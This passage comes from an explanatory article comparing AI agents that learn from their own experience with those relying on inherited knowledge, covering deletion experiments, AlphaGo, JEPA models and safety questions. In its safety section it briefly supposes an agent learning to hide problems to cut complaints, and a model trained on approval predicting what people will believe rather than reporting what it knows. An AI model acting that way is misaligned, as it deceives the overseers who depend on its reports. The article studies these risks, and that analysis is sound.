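| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

The two groups had identical weights, so the differences must come from the files. The fresh copies could also explore during their test hour, so the comparison measures only what the 30 earlier hours added, not everything an agent can learn on the island.

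The tower goal includes a rule that the agents were unlikely to know beforehand. The twelve original cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to throw the rock hard enough for the impact to create new cubes. The designers added this rule to see whether agents would discover it, and nearly all did. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of the technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, the number that the original cubes allow. Its scores on the other three goals did not change significantly.

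A second deletion removed notes on a way of throwing. Six agents had discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it mid-jump, which the designers didn't know their simulator allowed. Without its notes, one agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. It also put more objects on the Spire than before, perhaps because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

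In the third deletion, the team erased one agent's false written belief that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. The agent then built taller towers. The team's replay page, *Is this Machine Playing?*, describes a mistaken belief about placing blocks that cut an agent's tower count by an order of magnitude. An agent that misreads its experience can do worse than one with no experience, since two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any fresh copy's.

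Agents sometimes corrected their own notes. One had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed. It later tried again at a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as a step to reach the Spire. Another agent never wrote down how to combine a jump with a move, and it never got onto a raised platform during its 30 hours or in the tests.

The deletions involved only three agents, with five runs of each version on each goal. Even if no deletion had any effect, the resulting twelve comparisons would have about a 46% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. The fall to two towers is much more convincing than a significance test alone would suggest, because the number of cubes predicts it.

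Deleting a note can show that the agent was using it, but not that its content came from the island, because agents can also write down inherited beliefs. One agent concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape. The island has no simulated air, and the measurements the agent compared weren't comparable. The explanation presumably came from what the model had read about flying rings. If the agent had started throwing the ring at distant targets, erasing the note might have changed its behaviour just as erasing a real discovery would.

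The mid-jump throw is a mixed case. Real objects also keep the velocity of whoever throws them, so a language model could expect the effect from its training, but it could not know whether this simulator included it. One agent tested this by predicting that a throw made while falling would not go as high, and it didn't. The observation could have refuted the belief that the effect holds on the island, so that belief is derived, even if the idea was inherited.

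Deletion can also fail to detect knowledge that an agent quickly regains. The fresh copies may have learned to stack blocks within an hour, which would explain why they built towers as tall as the experienced agents did. Deletion is also much harder when beliefs are stored in a network's weights, because there is no single passage to remove.

### Restricting the training data by date

Testers can also control what an agent could have inherited by limiting its training data to text written before a certain date. Suppose a software company reversed the meaning of a command's option in June 2025. One language model was trained only on text from before 2025, and another on text up to the end of that year. Only the later model predicts the new behaviour before running the command, but both predict it after five tries. The earlier model must have learned the change from those tries, since its training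 data could not have contained it. The later model's prediction after the tries could come from its training data, the tries, or both.

This test is expensive because it requires training a separate model for each date. The models should also match in size and amount of training text. Otherwise, the earlier model might do worse because it learned from less text, and testers could mistake its general weakness for the lack of a particular fact.

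Later information can also get into the earlier model's data. A web page first published in 2023 may include a correction from 2025, and the company may have announced the change months before making it. Even if all the text is dated perfectly, a model might guess the change from similar programs that had always used the option in the new way.

An easier approach is to test the unmodified model in an environment built after its training ended. Cloos and colleagues point out that their island did not exist when the language model was trained, so the model can't have memorised where the platforms were. The public ARC-AGI-3 games can't be used this way with GPT-5.6 Sol, because it came out after them.

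But a new environment can follow rules that a model already knows from training. Cubes on the island fall when an agent lets go of them and can support other cubes, as any model trained on ordinary text would expect. The island is too recent for a model to have inherited knowledge of its map or of the rock that makes cubes, but the model could still have inherited its knowledge of gravity.

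## Should agents rely on experience or on inherited knowledge?

An agent should usually start with inherited knowledge and trust its own experience when the two conflict, but how much it should rely on each depends on the environment. Researchers disagree about which source will matter more as agents improve.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions. David Silver had a central role in Google DeepMind's game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the reinforcement learning textbook mentioned earlier.

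Silver and Sutton argue that human data limits what an agent can learn. Records contain only what people have already found out, so they can't include an undiscovered theorem or drug. Human ratings have a similar limit. If an expert judges a plan before anyone tries it, the agent can't learn that a plan the expert dislikes would have worked. Silver and Sutton would score a health assistant on measurements such as its user's sleep and resting heart rate, not on an expert's opinion of its advice.

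They also argue that an agent can't correct inherited errors without feedback from the world. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each set of ideas by experimenting, and more text from the same period probably wouldn't have helped.

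An agent trained on records can answer questions more accurately than any of the people who wrote them, so the ceiling is not firm. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority answer is then right about 98% of the time. But if all 101 learned the same false theory at school, the majority will be wrong, and so will a model trained on their answers. The argument about uncorrected errors is therefore stronger than the argument about a ceiling.

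Even that argument applies only to agents that never check what they inherited. Silver and Sutton themselves want agents to test inherited assumptions against reality. One of their main examples, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with software that checks proofs.

### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

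Programs that play the board game Go provide the best evidence that learning from experience can surpass learning from human records. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then beat the 2016 version by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess, shogi and Go.

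AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than its predecessor, so the 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of training on human games. DeepMind made a closer comparison by training a network of the same design to imitate expert players. This network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than a day of self-play.

That comparison shows that self-play can do better than imitation alone. It leaves open whether human games are a bad place to start, because the imitating network was never trained further through self-play. AlphaGo Master, which was trained first on human games and then through self-play, lost by 89 games to 11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days. But Master also used hand-designed features, which may have contributed to the loss.

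AlphaZero is weaker evidence for learning world models from experience than for learning strategy. Its developers gave it the rules, so it started with a perfect world model and only had to learn how to play well. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, started without this advantage. It learned its own model for looking ahead and matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go.

However, all these programs could practise using almost nothing but computing power, and losing a game did no damage. A person playing ten games a day would need about 1,340 years to play 4.9 million. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents did not progress from simulations with precisely defined rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world.

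### The case for inherited knowledge

Yang blames this gap on the time and resources that interaction takes. Agents have surpassed people where each attempt takes little of either, as in games and competition mathematics. But in machine-learning engineering, one action can mean training a model for days, and checking a scientific result can take months. At one try a day, the 385 tries needed to estimate a success rate to within 5 percentage points would take more than a year.

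Slow feedback also makes it harder to learn a policy directly, because the policy may have changed considerably by the time an action's results arrive. A standard correction weights each old trial by the probability of its action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If each update makes a rare action 5% more likely, this ratio exceeds 11 after 50 updates, and a few old trials can dominate what the agent learns. Those trials are still good evidence about the environment, because its rules don't depend on the agent's policy. An agent with slow feedback therefore has a particular reason to learn a world model.

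Some experience is also too harmful to gather. Yang warns that an agent practising on a live user account could move money or do something irreversible on the internet. An agent can learn from text that mixing bleach with ammonia produces a toxic gas, which would be dangerous to discover by experiment.

Records can also hold far more than one agent could collect. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained world models on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours with the robots' actions. A single robot working eight hours a day would need more than two years to collect that much. A real robot arm then used the models to plan how to reach a result shown in a picture. Larger models did better at grasping, lifting and moving objects, and only those with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping. But the training data included many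 recordings of the same type of arm, so these trials don't show how well the knowledge would transfer to an unfamiliar robot.

### *From Word to World*

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer evidence for both sides. They had language models predict how five text environments would respond to an action. They also fine-tuned (further trained) small models on tens of thousands of recorded interactions per environment. The table gives the percentage of responses each model predicted exactly.

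| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 65 | 77 | 99.9 |
| Science laboratory (SciWorld) | 57 | 73 | 98.6 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 18 | 49 | 71 |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 59 | 57 | 79 |
| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0 | 0 | 49 |

Claude could predict most household responses before seeing any examples, which favours inherited knowledge. However, ALFWorld had been public for years, so Claude's training data may have included transcripts of it. Seeing three examples greatly improved its predictions in some environments. In TextWorld, part of that improvement probably came from learning the expected wording, because the test rejected correct predictions that were worded differently. For the same reason, the fine-tuned model's 71% is a lower bound.

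The fine-tuned model beat Claude in every environment, so records of interaction can teach a small model things that a much larger one did not learn from general training. But GPT-4o had gathered most of those records, so the small model's beliefs were still inherited by the definition used here. The small model also started from pretrained weights, and the household and laboratory tests gave it a full description of the starting state. Even in the structured environments, accuracy levelled off only after about 20,000 trajectories, so these results provide little evidence about learning on a small interaction budget.

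The records also had to cover the right behaviour. Li and colleagues trained one world model for SciWorld on 4,000 of GPT-4o's trajectories and another on 1,000 from each of four agents. They had GPT-4o-mini, which had contributed to neither set, plan inside each model, and replayed its actions in the real environment. With the first model, it succeeded about half as often as when it worked directly in the real environment, and with the second, about 80% as often. The absolute gain was small, from 6% of tasks to 10%, and agents that had contributed to the mixed records did not benefit on average.

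A few new observations could make up for gaps in the records. In the online shop, the world model had difficulty generating realistic search results. When the team started its simulations with real ones, GPT-4o's plans went from 56% as effective as direct interaction to nearly as effective. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* notes that the study leaves out Sutton's main concern, how to keep learning without forgetting.

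### LeCun's position

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now executive chairman of AMI Labs, rejects language as the basis for intelligence, but he doesn't expect agents to learn everything by acting either. In *World Models*, an April 2026 lecture that shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, he asks why AI can pass the bar exam but can't learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He attributes human learners' speed to already understanding a good deal about the physical world, mostly from watching it.

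LeCun has often supported this by comparing how much data children and language models take in. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. The total is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. Bytes are a poor measure of what a child can learn, since a thousand hours of looking at a wall would add trillions of bytes but teach the child little. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that text leaves out a lot that every child has seen.

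LeCun favours a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts a compressed description of what will happen next. Unlike Dreamer, it doesn't have to reconstruct the whole image, so it can ignore details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), from AMI and several universities, stacks several of these models. Each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below it. The top level plans a route to the goal and passes its first predicted state down as a target, and the lowest level turns its target into movements. The models learned from recorded observations and actions, without rewards. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 73% of the time with three levels, compared with 18% with one. Adding a fourth level lowered the figure to 63%. Three levels did badly at pushing a block, probably because the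 recordings for that task were short.

LeCun also co-wrote a paper on what to do when recordings no longer match the environment. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, point out that planning can fail when a frozen world model becomes inaccurate, so their model continues to adapt while it acts. His research therefore uses recordings to build a model and experience to correct it. (French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) credits AMI with *RoboJEPA* as well, but that paper comes from Meta's research laboratory, FAIR.)

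Silver's new company is taking a more radical approach. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he regards language models as fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge. The company's investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its system will use no pre-training or imitation and will learn in a world built to teach it. If so, the people who build that world will put a lot of knowledge into its design, and the system may face the same gap between simulation and reality as earlier agents.

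Ineffable Intelligence has arranged to use Google's computers (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). It has also recruited senior researchers (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). But searches in late 2026 found no research paper from the company, so outsiders can't yet judge its approach.

### Is learning from experience safe?

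Silver and Sutton accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, but they also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can notice that a machine has broken down or that people are upset, and change what it does. People can gradually correct a badly chosen reward. Real experiments take time, which may slow AI self-improvement.

Most of these benefits depend on people noticing mistakes while they can still undo them. Gradual correction comes too late for an irreversible accident, and an agent rewarded for causing fewer complaints could learn to hide problems. Practising mostly inside a world model, as Yang recommends, would also weaken the natural limit on how fast the agent learns, because it would no longer have to wait for results from the real world.

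In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that would model the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighting each theory by its probability. The system could also block other agents' actions when the estimated chance of harm was too high. Keeping the model apart from goals should also stop it from inflating predicted rewards, a problem the DayDreamer team had to guard against.

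A system like this would still depend on records and on experiments that somebody chooses to run. Where the evidence fits two rules equally well, it could only report the uncertainty, which would be much safer than a confident guess. Its separation from goals could also be fragile. If someone repeatedly asked it which action would best achieve an aim and carried out the answers, the combination would be an agent.

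### Concepts people can't read

A model that an agent derives for itself may divide the world differently than people do. In 2011, Peter de Blanc described an *ontological crisis*, which occurs when an agent replaces its world model and its goal no longer clearly refers to anything in the new one. Suppose a robot's goal is to keep a door closed, and its model represents the door only as open or closed. With practice, it learns a better model that tracks the door's angle and the latch's position. The old goal doesn't specify whether a door that is shut but unlatched counts as closed.

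De Blanc suggested matching the states of the two models by how they respond to the agent's actions, then transferring the goal from one model to the other. This method might count an unlatched door as open, because it moves when the robot pushes it, as an open door does. An owner who wanted the door closed only to keep the heat in would disagree, because the match doesn't reflect the reason for the goal.

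Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu raised a related problem in 2021. A model may contain the answer to a person's question in a form that the person can't read. Training it to give answers that people approve of could teach it to predict what they will believe rather than report what it has worked out. John Wentworth is more hopeful. He argues that very different learners will tend to arrive at similar concepts, because the same summaries of a situation are useful for predicting what happens elsewhere.

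The evidence so far is mixed. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Later work extracted less familiar concepts from AlphaZero, and four grandmasters solved more of the related puzzles after studying examples. In the maze experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a small network could read the robot's position from every level of the model, but it could recover less detail about the robot's body from the higher levels. However, the networks that learned planetary orbits accurately implied force laws that physicists would not recognise.

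Inherited models have an advantage here because their training text is full of human concepts. A language model has learned something about what people mean by a closed door and why they might want one. But it has also learned human mistakes, and its internal activity can be as hard to interpret as AlphaZero's. A model's form matters as well as its source. When a coding agent writes the rules of a game as a program, people can inspect them even if the agent learned every rule by playing.

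### When each source should dominate

Suppose a robot has records of how often its grip holds on other glasses, and the true rate for the glass in front of it typically differs from the recorded rate by b. The robot's own average over n tries has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate. The two estimates are equally accurate when:

n = p(1 − p)/b²

With p near 0.5 and b at 0.1, n is 25. After 25 tries, the robot should give both estimates equal weight, and with more tries it should trust its own average more. Records of a million grips are hardly more useful than records of a thousand, because more data about other glasses can't remove the mismatch with this one. If b is only 0.02, the records are worth 625 tries.

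The mismatch is small when the records cover situations like the robot's own, and it grows as the environment changes. If the success rate drifts at random by about 2 percentage points a month, the typical error after 25 months is 2 × √25, or 10 points. Records that were worth 625 tries after one month are worth only 25 by then. The robot should therefore rely mainly on inherited knowledge for things that hardly change, such as how glass breaks, and on its own recent experience for things that change often, such as which cupboard the glasses are in.

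Those 25 tries would break about a dozen glasses, which may be acceptable. Learning from experience that an action is safe can take many more tries. An agent with no relevant knowledge needs about 30,000 tries without any harm to be 95% confident that an action does harm less than once in 10,000 tries. If the harm would be serious, most of that evidence has to come from records or tests on something expendable.

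An agent can also use an inherited model to check an irreversible step, such as a purchase in WebShop, just before taking it. When Li and colleagues let GPT-4o test its choice in the trained world model up to ten times before buying, its success rate rose from 29% to 35%. With up to 50 tests, it reached 37%, but several other agents did worse with a limit of 50 than with a limit of ten or less.

When the records don't cover a situation and mistakes would do little harm, as in an invented game, the agent should try things. The choice is harder if a mistake would be serious. An agent that comes across an unlabelled valve in a chemical plant should ask somebody who works there, rather than rely on what it has read about valves in general or turn the valve to see what happens.
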